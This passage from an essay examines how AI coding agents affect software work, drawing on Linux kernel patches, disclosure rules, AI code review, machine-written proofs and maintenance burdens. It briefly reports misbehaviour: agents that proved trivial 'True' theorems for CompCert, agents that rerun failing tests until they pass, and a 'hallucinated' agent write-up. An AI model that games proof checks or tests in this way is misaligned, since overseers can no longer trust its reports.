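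Commits rose by 28 to 38 percent whether or not a project had instruction files. But among the projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53 percent without the files and 27 percent with them. If two of these projects started out equally complex, the one without the files would end up about 20 percent more complex. Warnings also rose 1.7 times as much without them.

A few pages of instructions take little effort to write, so a small team might as well write them. But the instructions may not have caused the difference, because careful developers are probably more likely to write them. In the company repositories, people never changed 74 percent of these files after adding them. OpenAI's team found that its big instruction file soon went out of date, so a file that nobody updates seems unlikely to halve the growth in complexity by itself. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also mention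 engineering discipline and better models as possible explanations, and regard their result as a hypothesis to test.

### Torvalds's page-cache patches

The Linux kernel shows what review can add when an expert directs the agent. Torvalds had Claude Code write eight page-cache patches, published on 10 October 2026, that change how Linux reads recently used file data from memory.

Shutsemau's *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, an earlier attempt to make short reads faster, describes the five steps of a normal read. The kernel finds the cached data, adds one to a counter to show that the data is in use, checks that it still belongs to the file, copies it to the program, and subtracts one from the counter. When many threads read the same file, they slow each other down because they all have to update the same counter.

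Torvalds's patches leave out the counter for certain reads. To make this safe, the kernel waits briefly before reusing memory that has left the cache, so that a reader can finish copying from it. On his laptop, eight threads reading 16 bytes from one file went from about 10 million reads a second to between 30 and 33 million. A single thread went only from about 8 million to nearly 9 million, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) reports. He had turned off some of the kernel's security protections for the tests.

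Claude Code wrote the code, the test programs and the first draft of the description. Its review led to a long list of unresolved problems, including possible regressions and the downside of leaving memory idle, but apparently missed a race condition that other developers soon found. The patches had not entered Linux by mid-October.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to AI in the kernel, quotes a report by the news site LWN in which Torvalds says it took six months to set up the tool so that it didn't give bad answers. He also ends each session with a couple of hours of automated clean-up that, for example, makes sure comments still match the code. A team that copied only the coding part of his routine would work faster but probably produce worse code.

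### Why tests miss this kind of fault

The published accounts of the October race give little detail, but a discussion of Shutsemau's patch a year earlier shows how such a fault can arise. Pedro Falcato, another kernel developer, described a case involving three threads. The first finds file data in the cache and is about to copy it. The second frees that memory, perhaps because someone has shortened the file. The third reuses the memory for secret data and makes it inaccessible to most of the kernel. The first thread then tries to copy from memory it can no longer read.

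Falcato called this race "rare, possibly theoretical". In *Re: [PATCH] mm/filemap: Implement fast short reads*, Torvalds (2025) asked why the patch's own check wouldn't catch it. The code compared a sequence number before and after the copy, so it could detect whether the memory had been reassigned. Falcato was probably concerned that the kernel might crash during the copy, before the second check. He suggested using a copying function that can handle such a failure.

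An ordinary test runs a program's threads in whatever order the computer chooses. Three threads that each take five steps can run in 756,756 different orders, and perhaps only a few of those cause a failure.

If a fault spoils one read in a billion, a test that makes a million reads has about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it. A busy server making 30 million reads a second would trigger it about every 33 seconds. Developers can improve their chances of finding it by running tests for longer, adding deliberate delays, or using tools that try many different orders of execution. But an agent that simply reruns failed tests, as OpenAI's agents often do, may discard the only evidence of the fault if the test passes the next time.

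### The changed rule on disclosing AI help

In December 2025, Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed written guidance for AI-assisted contributions to Linux, covering licences, sign-off and attribution. During 2026, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches made with AI. The tag named the model at first, but in July Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, had it changed to a plain "LLM", arguing that naming models gave the companies that sell them free advertising and gave developers very little information.

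By October, maintainers wanted to drop the tag as well. About 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming release carried the tag, but developers thought AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so reviewers couldn't infer from a missing tag that a commit was made without AI. On 15 October, Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, treated the change as settled. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that several prominent maintainers supported the change but that it had not yet been merged.

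Under the change, maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the email that introduces it instead of the permanent record of changes, according to the LWN report that LPAR quotes. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a later defect. That is a loss for anyone studying the quality of such code, though the tag was never a good basis for such a study because most AI users left it out.

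Linux kernel contributors take full responsibility for what they submit, whatever tools they use. Despite this rule, kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued for clear expectations about AI. Torvalds answered that developers should understand what they are doing and that banning a tool makes no sense. Torvalds also wants to make it harder for new people to contribute. Four months earlier, Ladybird had closed its pull requests to outsiders.

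### Agents as reviewers

If reviewers' time is the bottleneck, agents can do some of the reviewing too. Linux developers already use Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches. In June 2026, Gladyshev (2026) wrote in *Re: [PATCH v4 0/2] mm: improve folio refcount scalability* that Sashiko had found a race in his patch to speed up the counters on cached data. The race occurs only if the computer interrupts a thread just after it has reduced a counter to zero, which a person could easily overlook and a test might never reproduce. *Re: [PATCH] mm/readahead: no PG_readahead on EOF* reports that a month earlier Sashiko found what a developer called "a little race" in a change to how Linux reads files ahead of time.

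These examples show what an agent can find, but not how often it raises a false alarm or misses a real fault. False alarms take up experts' time. In December 2025, Sasha Levin submitted a fix for a race with help from Claude Opus 4.5. Matthew Wilcox, a senior memory-management developer, called its explanation "a very convincingly worded writeup that's hallucinated". Levin (2025) replied in *Re: [RFC PATCH 1/1] iomap* that he had spent a few hours on the problem, and he posted the full test log. There was some evidence of a problem, but two experienced people still had to work out whether the agent's explanation was right.

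A small team should probably have agents review every change, because agent review costs little compared with an expert's time. Using a different model from the one that wrote the code, or at least a fresh session, would help keep the reviewer from starting with the same assumptions. The team can then read the riskiest parts itself, such as the code that separates one program or website from another.

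### Proofs by machine

A formal proof can rule out some faults completely. Programmers write down what a program must do or must never do in a mathematical language. They then write a proof that the program always meets this requirement, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The proof covers every input that its statement includes, not just the inputs someone has tested.

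Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The best-known example of it is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying a kernel the size of Ginux would take about 320 person-years and 3.2 million lines of proof.

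*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries.

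The proofs establish much less about each library than the seL4 proof does about its kernel. For example, the result for one RISC-V library shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of ordinary testing could show this. But the result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that use the library in other ways, and it doesn't show that the library gives correct answers. Since the test programs have only one thread, it also doesn't cover races like the one in Torvalds's patches. Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by 123 would therefore be meaningless, although Claude's project would have been a great deal of work for specialists.

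Someone also has to check that the theorems state the right properties. Kleppmann's argument covers invalid proofs, but a proof checker also accepts a valid proof of a useless statement. It would have accepted the "True" theorems in the agents' first version of CompCert.

Theorem Labs' earlier work, *lf-lean*, suggests one way to reduce this burden. People define once how to generate the correct specification for a whole type of task, and agents can then complete any number of such tasks without further human checking. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification for translating code from Rocq to Lean. Translation suits this approach because the new version must always do the same as the old one. A new browser feature has no equally simple rule, although a team could write one for a narrow part of the browser, such as the code that stops one website from reading another's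 data. A small team would probably get the most from proofs by starting there.

### What a small team has to supply for years

Established systems need constant repair, even in their oldest parts. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel* (2026) counted 59 meaningful commits to Linux in a single day in September. One fixed a fault that silently destroyed data. A program can tell Linux that it no longer needs some memory but may reuse it later. If the program then writes new data there, the processor marks the memory as changed so that Linux will keep the data. For large blocks of memory, Linux could lose that mark and discard the new data. A new kernel could easily contain a similar fault, and with only a few users, the fault might go unnoticed for years.

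The same day's changes also restored Wi-Fi and cameras on some laptops. A small team can't keep up with all new hardware, but it can choose to support a few computers, or only virtual machines, as Ginux does. Browser makers have an easier time because the operating system handles most devices.

Security fixes are harder to postpone because when someone reports a flaw, the team has to confirm it, repair it and get the update to users before attackers exploit it. If the source code is public, the repair may show attackers where the flaw was. The team must also release updates when someone finds a flaw in a library it uses. Having someone on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, since a week has 168 hours. Agents could check reports and prepare fixes overnight, which would make round-the-clock coverage much more manageable for three or four people, but the team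 would still want a person to decide whether to send an urgent update to every user.

Websites also keep adopting new features, and programs start using new system calls. Agents are good at adding support for these when there are tests. Programs that depend on undocumented behaviour are harder to support, because even a correct fix to the browser or operating system can break them. A team can collect such programs and run them before each release, but it mostly learns which ones to collect from user complaints.

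All this work tends to grow with the amount of code. Suppose, for illustration, that one person can maintain 200,000 lines. A team of five could then maintain a million lines, which Claude would produce in about four months at the 8,000 lines a day it wrote for SWB. Agents presumably also increase how much code one person can maintain, but nobody has measured by how much over several years. Until someone does, a team would be wise to leave out features it can't maintain, even if an agent could write them in an afternoon.

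Users also need to know who will be responsible for faults. In Linux, a named person takes responsibility for each contribution, and other maintainers can take over if that person leaves. A team of three can offer this only if at least two of them understand each important part of the system. Good notes and tests would help a successor, as would agents that can explain unfamiliar code. But a bank or hospital that depended on the system would probably also want a support contract, and the team would have to stay in business long enough to honour it.
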